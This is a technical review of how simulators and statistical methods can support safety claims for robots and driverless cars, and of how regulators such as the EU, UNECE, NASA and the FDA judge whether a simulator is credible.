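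The paper tests X4Val on a robot arm that stacks blocks, using 5,000 simulated runs, 100 real runs and 200 photographs of start positions taken without moving the robot. The photographs are easy to take and show how often difficult start positions occur. X4Val consistently gave a lower variance than the 100 real runs alone. In driving tests, it reduced the variance by 15 to 20% for a policy moved from the United States to Germany, and by 38.4% for a new version of a policy with five earlier versions. The second driving test used a detailed simulation in place of real driving. The intervals are again large-sample approximations, and the paper leaves the risk of extreme outcomes to future work.

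*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes paired correction in a test suite for delicate manipulation, such as fitting a peg into a hole. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that paired simulation saves up to a quarter of hardware trials, while the simpler measure of scoring a robot's progress instead of only its success saves about 45% when comparing two policies. In one case, establishing a difference took 18 trials with a continuous score and 80 with a yes-or-no score.

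Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators without pairing. Before each real trial, their method places an imaginary bet against every possible value of the real average. A collection of simulators determines the stakes, with more weight given to those that predicted earlier trials well. Bets against the true value have no expected profit, so the chance that they ever multiply the starting money by 20 is at most 5%. The method excludes every value whose bets reach that level, and the remaining values form the interval. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wide interval, but the 95% guarantee still holds, no matter when the tester stops.

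The intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those from nine other methods, but only about 10% narrower in the first ten trials. In two of the robot tests, the "simulators" were generic probability distributions unrelated to the robot, so simulating its physics can't explain the improvement there.

### Why rare failures remain expensive

All of these studies estimate averages, mostly of scores or errors that vary a good deal from run to run. A safety bound concerns an event that almost never happens. Let $b$ be the probability that a run is safe in simulation but fails in reality, and $c$ the probability of the reverse. Then

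$$p_{\text{real}}=p_{\text{sim}}+b-c$$

Simulation can estimate $p_{\text{sim}}$ as precisely as the tester likes, but only paired trials provide evidence about $b$. If none of $n$ random pairs was safe in simulation but failed in reality, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on $b$ of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 60 pairs, the bound is 4.9%.

More simulated runs can't lower this limit. Suppose two robots behave identically in simulation. The first never fails in reality when its simulated copy is safe, while the second does so in 4.9% of runs. The second robot has a 5% chance of showing no such failure in 60 paired trials, and its results then look like those of the first. More simulated runs wouldn't help the tester distinguish the robots, because those runs are the same for both. Sixty real trials without a failure also give a limit of 4.9% on the real failure probability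 without any simulator, so the simulated runs have added nothing. To get $b$ below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 pairs without such a failure, which is also the number of real runs needed without a simulator.

The same limit applies to Chen and Weng's bets. A safe run can multiply the money by at most $1/(1-p)$ in a bet against a candidate failure probability $p$. Reaching 20 times the starting money from safe runs alone therefore takes about $3/p$ real trials, even if the simulators yield the best possible stakes.

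Angelopoulos and colleagues' method can also estimate quantiles, such as the drift that a drone exceeds in 1 of 10,000 flights. But the rectifier then compares how often real and simulated flights exceed a given drift, and exceeding it is again a rare yes-or-no event.

The correction works better if the tester sees enough failures to compare. Suppose failures have the same small probability $p$ in simulation and in reality, and a share $s$ of the real failures also occur in the matching simulated runs. The correlation is then $(s-p)/(1-p)$, which is almost exactly $s$ for rare failures. The table gives the saving with unlimited simulation and the best weight. The last column gives the number of paired trials needed to estimate a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% (one standard error).

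| Failures common to both worlds | Real trials saved | Paired trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 25% | 750,000 |
| 90% | 81% | 190,000 |
| 99% | 98% | about 20,000 |
| 99.5% | 99% | about 10,000 |

Cutting the number of real trials by 99% therefore requires the simulation and the real system to share about 99.5% of their failures. Even then, the 10,000 real trials still needed would take 200 days at the pace of the track tests with the pedestrian dummy. An overlap of five in eight, as in those tests, would cut the number of real trials by only 39%.

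Confirming a high overlap is harder still. To show with 95% confidence that the simulator reproduces at least 99.5% of real failures, the tester would have to observe 598 real failures and reproduce every one in simulation. At 1 failure in 10,000 runs, that takes about 6 million real runs.

A large overlap also requires the real and simulated flights to have the same gusts, just as comparing complete paths did. If the simulator draws its own gusts, the example drone and its simulated copy almost never fail on the same flight, so the correlation is practically zero. The paired method would then save no real trials, even with a perfect simulator that gives exactly the right failure probability.

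### Choosing real tests where the simulator signals danger

When nearly all random pairs of simulated and real trials include no failure, a tester can learn more by running more of the real trials under conditions where the simulator predicts failure. Suppose the simulator predicts failure in 1% of conditions, and a robot fails in 20 of 50 real trials drawn at random from those. These conditions then contribute an estimated 40% of 1%, or 0.4 percentage points, to the real failure probability, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. If the robot failed only under these conditions, a tester drawing from all conditions at random would need about 8,300 real trials for the same precision.

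The calculation depends on the remaining 99% of conditions being safe. If the tester also runs 50 random trials in those conditions and sees no failure, the failure probability there could still be 5.8%, more than ten times the 0.4% found where the simulator predicted danger. Only more trials without a failure in the conditions where the simulator predicts no danger can lower this figure, so the limit of $3/n$ applies again.

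Searching for failures is easier than estimating how often they happen. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a system that is easy to test, such as a simulator, to choose tests for a target system that is harder to test. They train a model on the few results from the target system and use the control-variate formula to combine the model's predictions with the easier system's results for similar situations. They then pick a varied batch of situations that look dangerous, test the target system in them and retrain the model. They vary the batch because the search could otherwise keep finding the same failure.

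The method found up to twice as many failures as random testing and other search methods. One test combined a simulator with 30 trials per search on a physical four-legged robot. About 60% of the real trials were failures, compared with 50% for a competing search method, and about 20% were severe, compared with none. These figures are averages over only two repetitions. Two of the other three tests used a simulation in place of the real system, and the third used recorded driving images.

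Cheap results helped less where failures were concentrated. In driving scenarios, their correlation with the model's predictions was only about 0.15 in the regions with failures, so the formula gave them little weight. In the test on driving images, the cheap system raised the share of failures the model recognised from 18% to 49%, but the model still missed about half.

Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that situations that look safe in the low-fidelity system can still cause severe failures in the high-fidelity one. Their search found some of these, including cases in which a robot arm grasped a can in the low-fidelity simulator but not in the high-fidelity one. It could find them because it also explores situations unlike those already tested. But it gives no upper limit on how many such failures remain, and because it chooses its tests deliberately, the share that fail isn't an estimate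 of the failure probability.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) estimates performance from up to 100 real trials, selected by camera angle, table height and object position. A statistical model then predicts performance for the untested combinations of these factors. This works for a fixed list of combinations if performance changes in a regular way between them. A failure that occurs only at one untested combination would not show up in the trial results the model uses to make its predictions.

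## How much real-world evidence is needed if the simulator is not trusted?

A tester who doesn't trust the simulator can instead count failures of the real system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long that would take for flight software required to fail at most once in a billion 10-hour flights. Software that just meets this requirement averages about 10 billion hours between failures, so seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

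One shortcut is to extrapolate from the improvement testers see as they remove bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers could also let three separately written programs vote, so that the system fails only when at least two of them fail together. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in 10 billion hours. But if shared mistakes make programs fail together once in 10 million hours, the system fails over 300 times as often as calculated, and a century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show that a model assuming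 independence is wrong, but can't show that it is accurate for extremely rare failures. A simulator also replaces testing with a model, so their argument applies to it too.

### 275 million miles

Cars have a less extreme target. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. They applied the zero-failure formula with one mile in place of one rollout:

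$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would have to do so without a single death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. The same formulas give much smaller numbers for more common events:

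| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate that rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The time needed to drive enough test miles depends on the size of the fleet. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Waymo, the project's successor, had passed 20 million by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). A fleet of 2,500 taxis driving 300 miles a day each would cover 275 million miles in a year. The RAND report's figure is 400 years for 8.8 billion miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that a larger fleet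 would need less time. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. The objection is fair, but a larger fleet would still have to drive the same number of miles.

A large fleet will probably be involved in some deaths. The exact bound requires about 435 million miles to support the same claim with one death, and about 578 million with two.

The calculation also assumes that the car never changes. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles in a year without a death but receives new software every two months. Each of the six versions drives about 46 million miles, which is only enough to bound its death rate at 6.5 per 100 million miles, six times the human rate. Pooling the year's miles gives a tighter bound of 1.09, but that bound applies to the average of the six versions. The average could meet it even if the newest version had six times the human death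 rate, provided the first five had a rate of zero.

Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, agrees that it is normally wrong to assume that the car doesn't change. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is clearly overoptimistic.

### Adding what was known before the road test

Strigini's main objection to the RAND calculation is that it counts only the miles driven, even though nobody puts a car on the road without some reason to think it is safe. With Zhao, Salako and others, he developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines that earlier confidence with evidence from failure-free driving.

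Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before the test. An assessor can rarely justify one, and when failures are rare the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. Zhao, Salako and colleagues require much less of the assessor, who states a confidence $\theta$ that the car's death rate per mile is at most an engineering goal $\epsilon$. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and their method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

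Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the death rate is at most $p$, where $p$ is higher than $\epsilon$. After $n$ miles without a death, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above $p$, where the car is barely too dangerous and the test is least likely to reveal it. The confidence in the claim is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

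In their example, $p$ is the human rate and the goal is a hundred times lower, or about one death in 9 billion miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence in the claim requires odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

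If one death occurs, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by the same method. This is because the worst prior now puts the 90% on a nearly perfect car, whose rate is one death in $10^{15}$ miles (the lowest the example allows). A death would be so improbable for such a car that observing one would be strong evidence for the dangerous alternative.

The method can also apply evidence from old software to a new version. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. Frequent updates are therefore practical only if developers can show almost conclusively that each one is no less safe than the last.

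*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, by Salako and Muhammad (2026), summarises a related proposal by Bishop and colleagues. The operator deploys in stages instead of claiming a very low failure rate at the start. Early evidence supports only a prediction of safe operation over a limited period, and the operator expands the deployment as safe driving strengthens that prediction.

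### When the earlier confidence is wrong

The method is conservative about the shape of the prior, but it takes the 90% starting confidence as given. If the evidence justified only 50%, the 69 million miles would raise confidence to 68%, not 95%. If it justified 10%, they would raise confidence to 19%. An assessor who starts at 95% already has the required confidence and needs no miles.

The 69 million miles of driving offer little protection against this mistake. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of completing them without a death, and a car twice as dangerous has a 22% chance. In the RAND test of 275 million miles, those chances fall to 5% and 0.25%.

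Zhao, Salako and colleagues mention simulation as one source of prior confidence, along with checks on simple backup systems that can bring the car to a safe stop. But a simulated bound at 90% confidence doesn't make it 90% likely that the real car meets the goal. An assessor would also have to know how often real cars with such simulated results met the goal, and the hardware comparisons published so far are much too small to establish this. In the example, the simulator would also have to be accurate at death rates a hundred times lower than the rate the road test is meant to rule out.

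Strigini and Bev Littlewood made a similar point about airliners in 1993. By Strigini's account, the flying done before certification added almost nothing to confidence in a limit of one accident in a billion hours. Nearly all of that confidence had to come from other evidence, and they didn't think that evidence could support it.

Methods meant to be cautious can also give results that are too optimistic. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues show that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad find a similar problem with records that lack detail, using the example of a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. If the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm,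 even an analysis intended to be cautious can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

Interpreting real-world data may also depend on a simulator. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, often by simulation, and Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the model.

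### Testing a new policy on the old one's data

A company that already operates a safe policy can also use real runs of that policy as evidence about a new one. Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, tests the new policy on those runs before the new policy controls the machine. Dejavu uses the simulator only to train the new policy.

Dejavu applies importance sampling to the policy's actions instead of the conditions, so the old policy has to choose its actions with some randomness. If it brakes half the time in a certain situation and the candidate would brake 60% of the time, a step on which it brakes gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and one on which it doesn't gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Multiplying the weights of all actions $a_i$ in states $s_i$ up to step $t$ gives

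$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate and $\pi$ the old policy. If the tester multiplies the safety cost of each step by this weight, the average over the old policy's runs equals the candidate's expected cost. The formula contains no physics, because both policies face the same real machine, and the probabilities of how it responds cancel out. A bad simulator therefore can't bias the estimate.

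The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, keeping its actions close to the old policy's, then freeze it.
2. Reweight the real runs of the old policy and compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost.
3. If the bound is below the cost limit, deploy the candidate. It becomes the new baseline, and data collection starts afresh.
4. Otherwise, collect more runs of the old policy and check again. If the candidate still hasn't passed when the data budget runs out, or has little prospect of passing, refuse it and test the next one on the data already collected.

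The upper bound, like Chen and Weng's, is calculated from imaginary bets, so the tester can check it after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

With enough tests, one would eventually approve an unsafe policy by chance, so Dejavu divides a fixed error budget among them. The first baseline's series of tests gets half the budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the shares never add up to more than the whole. When a candidate passes, Dejavu also adds the error allowed for that test to the next series' share. The proof permits this because approving a safe policy uses up none of the allowed error. In the experiments, the budget was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was unsafe, so the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most 10%, however many updates follow.

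A poor simulator slows this process because it produces more unsafe candidates, which rarely pass, and safe candidates with a smaller margin below the cost limit. Tangri and Calliess show that when random variation dominates, halving that margin roughly quadruples the number of real runs a test needs.

### Three benchmarks and a limit that didn't hold

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. The "production" systems were also simulations, with different settings from the ones used for training. Each violation adds 1 per time step to a total in which later steps count less, and the limit applies to the expected value of that total.

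| Task | Violation | Cost limit | Production compared with training | Average weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | Speed above 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger | 0.80 |
| Navigation to a goal | Entering a hazard | 8 | Stronger motors, commands delayed by one step | 0.92 |
| Frozen lake | Stepping on icy tiles | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.98 |

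Dejavu kept within its error budget on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement, an older method that also tests candidates on existing data, was safe but hardly improved its policy. SPiDR, the training method that penalises disagreement between simulators, was also safe, but its penalty had to be tuned for each production system. A method that learned directly in production earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit. The experiment used too few seeds to confirm a 10% limit on unsafe deployment, because even 20 seeds without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of 14%.

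A larger problem is that the guarantee didn't strictly cover the experiments. It assumes that the cumulative weight never exceeds a known limit, which was about 2.7 here. Larger weights are cut down to the limit, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. If the assumption held, the average weight after this cut would be 1, but the last column of the table shows that it was below 1 on all three tasks.

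Tangri and Calliess also derive a bound on the resulting error. If the runner lost 20% of the weight at every step, its expected cost could be up to 20 higher than estimated, four times the limit of 5. The actual error was probably far smaller, because early steps lose less weight and count more, and most steps have zero cost. Separate evaluations of the deployed policies also supported their safety, but those evaluations ran the new policies hundreds of times in production, which the test is meant to make unnecessary.

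Long runs allow only very small policy updates, because small differences between the policies multiply over the steps and make the weights grow. Suppose each action follows a bell curve, and the candidate shifts its average by only 4.5% of a standard deviation. After 1,000 steps, about 8% of the old policy's runs would have weights above 2.7, and capping them at 2.7 would remove 29% of the total weight.

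### Failures the old policy never meets

Weighting can't show what happens in situations that are absent from the old policy's data. Suppose a drone's old policy climbs or descends with equal probability at each step, the candidate climbs 90% of the time, and the drone hits a power line if its first 20 steps are all climbs. The candidate would crash this way in 12% of its flights, but the old policy would in only one flight in a million. If the old policy flew 10,000 real flights, there would be a 99% chance that none of them crashed this way. If one did, its correct weight would be about 127,000, which the limit would reduce to 2.7.

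The assumption about weights formally excludes this candidate. A tester could also notice the problem, because the average weight kept would be far below 1, but Dejavu's passing rule doesn't include that check. If the old policy never takes an action that the candidate needs, the weight is infinite and no amount of data helps. Many controllers always choose the same action in the same state, so an operator would have to add randomness to them first.

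A limit on expected cost also permits rare disasters. The runner's total cost can reach about 100, so a policy that speeds for the whole of 5% of its runs and never in the others has an expected cost of about 5. A policy that speeds a little in every run can have the same expected cost. To limit the probability of a crash, the tester can set the cost to 1 for a failed run and 0 for a safe one, but certifying that failures are rare then takes many runs again. With weights of up to 2.7, the formulas in Tangri and Calliess imply at least 163,000 runs of the old policy to certify a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, even if no run fails. Testing the candidate directly would take 29,956 runs. Running the old policy may still be preferable, because it does useful work during those runs and the untested candidate endangers nobody.

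Dejavu also needs a safe policy to start with. The operator has to establish that policy's safety by design or by running it, so the first deployment still requires direct evidence. The runs must also be independent, and the machine must not change. A citywide power cut would violate the first condition, and worn propellers would violate the second. Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics and continuous operation without resets to future work.

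### A laboratory before the first deployment

Hsu, Ren and colleagues, in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023), address the first deployment by adding a stage between simulation and reality, modelled on the test tracks and mock warehouses that companies use before a launch. Their robot has one policy for reaching its goal and a backup policy for avoiding collisions. The backup policy takes over when a learned safety score predicts that the next action would lead to an unavoidable collision.

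Both policies first train in widely varied simulated rooms. In the Lab stage, they then train in conditions closer to deployment, while the backup policy prevents most accidents. Compared with earlier methods, this approach reduced safety violations by up to 77% during Lab training and up to 38% in later tests. The Lab rooms in the navigation experiments were also computer-generated, so this stage provided more realistic simulation rather than physical evidence.

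The Lab stage also produces a certificate, by a method known as PAC-Bayes. Instead of one policy, the robot has a probability distribution over policies, which the Lab training adjusts. The more the training changes that distribution, the more it may have overfitted to the Lab rooms, so the bound includes a penalty for the change. In one standard form, if no run fails in $N$ rooms, the failure probability is at most about

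$$\frac{D+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before Lab training, and $\delta$ is the accepted error rate. With 1,000 rooms, $D=5$ and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.2%. A fixed policy tested in 1,000 fresh rooms would get 0.3%. The looser bound allows the robot to learn from the same rooms that certify it. It also averages over the distribution of policies, so it doesn't certify any single policy drawn from it.

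Hsu and colleagues improved the bounds on performance and safety by 40% over earlier PAC-Bayes work and tested the approach on a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces. The robot generalised well, which supports the training method. But the bound holds in real homes only if the Lab rooms and the homes come from the same distribution, including the lighting, the floors and the robot's motors. Dejavu avoids that assumption by taking its data from the deployed machine, which is possible only once the machine is in service.

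## What do regulators accept as proof that a simulator is good enough?

Manufacturers can't drive enough miles before launch to show that a driverless car rarely kills anyone, so regulators accept simulated runs as part of the evidence if the manufacturer first shows that the simulator is credible. The official rules for cars, spacecraft and medical devices all call for a stated purpose for the simulator, comparisons with physical tests and an estimate of the remaining uncertainty. But they mostly let the applicant propose how closely the simulated results must match the physical ones, and they have no general requirement that the simulator reproduce the real failure probability.

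### The European procedure

The European Commission set out its rules in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, for fully automated vehicles. For simulated tests to count, the manufacturer must complete five steps:

1. Describe the simulator, the purpose of the tests, the assumptions and the known limitations, and list the scenarios used to check it.
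2. Check the code, estimate the numerical errors and find out which parameters affect the results most.
3. Compare simulated and real runs on chosen measures, such as how often the car detects an object, its speed over time or the moment it starts to brake.
4. Estimate the uncertainty in the input data, the parameters and the structure of the model, work out how it affects the results, and add suitable safety margins.
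5. Record all this in a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority, which must assess it and may also run physical tests.

The manufacturer sets the accuracy threshold for step 3 and must justify it for the purpose of the test. The EU's voluntary guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), explains that simulators differ too much for regulators to set meaningful thresholds for every kind.

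Step 4 resembles widening a bound to allow for the simulator's error, but the regulation gives no formula for the margin. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches, where possible, to measure uncertainty about the model's structure. Like SPiDR's comparison of randomised simulators, this can't reveal an error that all the models share.

In a footnote, the regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible limit for the car, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this limit takes about 30 million hours without a death. The regulation sets no tolerance for the simulator's error in estimating the death rate. If the manufacturer's thresholds cover only speeds and braking times, a simulator could meet all of them and still understate the death rate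 threefold.

Simulation alone is not enough for approval. The authority must also conduct or witness physical tests, for example with a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h. The regulation remains in force, with amendments made in March 2026 that changed, among other things, the manufacturer's duty to make safety arrangements with its suppliers (European Commission, 2026).

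### What the comparisons can detect

Ciuffo and colleagues describe many ways to compare a simulator with reality. Some use a single value, such as the fastest rate of turn during an emergency manoeuvre, while others use a whole curve, such as the car's speed over time. For curves, one measure is the Pearson correlation, where they treat a value near 1 as good agreement. As with failure rates, correlation can't detect a constant factor, such as a simulated car that always brakes half as hard as the real one. The formula as printed also ignores the sign, so a simulated car that steers left whenever the real one steers right would get a perfect score. Other measures in the guidance, such as the root-mean-square error, would detect both errors.

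When a manufacturer repeats the same test many times, it can also compare the distributions of results. Under the guidance, the manufacturer assumes that the simulator is accurate and rejects it only if the data contradict that assumption. A manufacturer that runs few physical tests is therefore less likely to find a reason to reject its simulator.

Suppose a car must stop within 32 metres. Its simulated stopping distances follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so it overshoots in 3.2 of 100,000 stops. The manufacturer checks the simulator with 100 real stops on a track. The table shows two errors the simulator might have:

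| Difference between real and simulated stops | Real overshoots in 100,000 stops | Likely result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Real stops are 15 cm longer on average | 11 | The error is noticed about 85% of the time |
| Same mean and spread, but real stops follow a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom | about 180 | The simulator usually passes |

The check usually misses the second error, even though that error causes far more overshoots. The guidance's methods include the t-test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The t-test compares averages, which are equal in the second row. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. Here that gap is only 0.038, and it occurs at ordinary stopping distances, about 35 centimetres from the mean. With 100 stops, the test rejects the simulator only if the observed gap is above about 0.134. The manufacturer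 would need about 1,260 stops to lower that threshold to 0.038.

Checking the 100 real stops for overshoots doesn't help much either, because there is an 84% chance of finding none. With only five real stops, the manufacturer would miss even the 15-centimetre error about nine times in ten.

### The United Nations rules

The UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and as of December 2026 it is due to take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries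 such as the United States have to turn into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, each country may adopt all or part of it, or explain why it can't.

The simulator requirements resemble the EU's. Under the draft, manufacturers must document the simulator's scope, limitations and numerical errors, and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results, according to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a summary by the simulation company rFpro. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that authorities may also require demonstrations, audits or additional tests.

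Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

Assessors also check whether the virtual, track and road tests together provide enough coverage to support the safety case, according to the paragraphs quoted in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a page by Foretellix, which sells testing software. Coverage measures how fully the test scenarios include the situations the vehicle may meet, not how often the vehicle fails in them. A manufacturer could cover dark traffic signals by simulating one car at one junction and still miss the queue for remote staff that held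 up Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

Officials are still working out how accurate a simulator must be. GlobalAutoRegs reports that credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins were among the open issues at a UN workshop on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations.

### NASA's credibility levels

NASA published its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers estimated the damage to the heat-resistant tiles with Crater, a formula fitted to tests with 3-cubic-inch projectiles. They put the foam's volume at up to 1,920 cubic inches.

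Crater predicted that the foam could cut through the tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the engineers discounted this result, partly because the formula had overestimated the damage from small pieces. But they had no evidence that it would also overestimate the damage from a piece 640 times as large. Crater's error on tiles didn't cause the accident, because the fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which has no tiles.

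The standard grades a simulation from 0 to 4 on several factors, including validation, the quality of the input data and the developers' knowledge of which inputs matter most. Ciuffo and colleagues reproduce the levels for validation from the 2016 edition:

| Level | Agreement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | The model's concept fits the problem | Whatever reference is available |
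| 2 | Most key outputs agree | A sufficiently similar system |
| 3 | All key outputs agree | The real system in a representative environment |
| 4 | All outputs agree | The real system over its full range, in its real environment |

The levels show a decision-maker where the evidence is weak. Crater's prediction for the large foam piece, for example, couldn't have reached level 3 or 4, because nobody had tested pieces of that size. The scale sets no numerical limit for how close the outputs have to be, and it doesn't list the failure rate as a required output. A project could include the failure rate, but it would need enough real failures for a comparison, and those data don't exist for a spacecraft that flies a few times.

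### Medical devices

ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018, ties the amount of evidence to the risk of the decision. The applicant first states the question and the simulation's role in answering it. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the risk, the more thoroughly the applicant has to check the code, the inputs and the agreement with experiments. The standard sets no universal tolerance, so applicants have to propose their own and defend it to the regulator.

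The harm a modelling error can do depends on what the simulator is used to decide. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, in place of animal trials for insulin controllers. These controllers read a glucose sensor and set the dose of an insulin pump. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures or death. The simulator was used only to decide whether a controller was ready for trials in people, where doctors could watch the patients and step in. A modelling error could have done far more harm if the simulator had replaced those trials too.

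The developers reported in 2009 that the simulator had 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They based these virtual patients on data from real people and showed that the simulator adequately represented glucose swings after meals. This is evidence about typical behaviour and the variety of patients, but a controller's most dangerous failures happen at low glucose levels.

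The original simulator was weaker at reproducing low blood sugar. Later studies showed that insulin's effect grows disproportionately once glucose falls below a certain level. In 2014 the developers described a version that included this effect and the hormone glucagon, which raises blood sugar. They reported that it reproduced episodes of low blood sugar better than the original. In 2018 they added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, which extended the simulator from single meals to whole days. The FDA had accepted the simulator before either improvement, so its acceptance did not prove that the simulator gave the right frequency of low blood sugar, especially overnight.

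A simulator with too few virtual patients can also miss rare failures. If a controller is dangerous only for patients with a trait found in 1 in 1,000 people, there is a 74% chance that a random group of 300 includes nobody with that trait.

### Beyond the validated range

The argument for these rules is that no regulator has to trust the simulator completely. Simulation can cover thousands of dangerous situations, track tests can check some of them physically, and monitoring can catch problems that both missed. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to report serious accidents without delay and to show every year that the car's record on the road is consistent with the safety assessed before launch. The yearly check compares that assessment with real failure rates, which the simulator's own validation does not do.

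How well this works depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day. At the footnote's limit of one death per 10 million hours, they would cause about 0.4 deaths a year. Three deaths in a year would be strong evidence that the fleet's death rate is above the limit, since a fleet at the limit would have less than a 1% chance of three or more. That chance would be about 70% if the real rate were ten times the limit, but only 4% if it were twice the limit. The regulation also requires reports on less serious events, such as emergency manoeuvres to avoid a collision, which could reveal some problems before anyone dies.

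The main objection is that people may trust a validated simulator in conditions where nobody has checked it. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope", but gives no method for showing this. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that validation can't guarantee accuracy everywhere, and want manufacturers to state the limits of the tested range and how far beyond it they use the simulator. For virtual spot checks under the UN rules, assessors should stay within the simulator's scope and capability, according to a European Commission proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

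Yet Ciuffo and colleagues also assume that manufacturers will use their simulators outside the tested range. To make this safer, they recommend checking the simulator's parts separately as well as together, and they give more credit to physics-based models than to curves fitted to data. This is sensible because a tyre model that is accurate on one wet road will probably work on another. But separate checks can miss combinations of conditions. If engineers test the camera model in low sun on dry roads and the brake model on wet roads at noon, neither test covers the glare of a low sun on a wet road.

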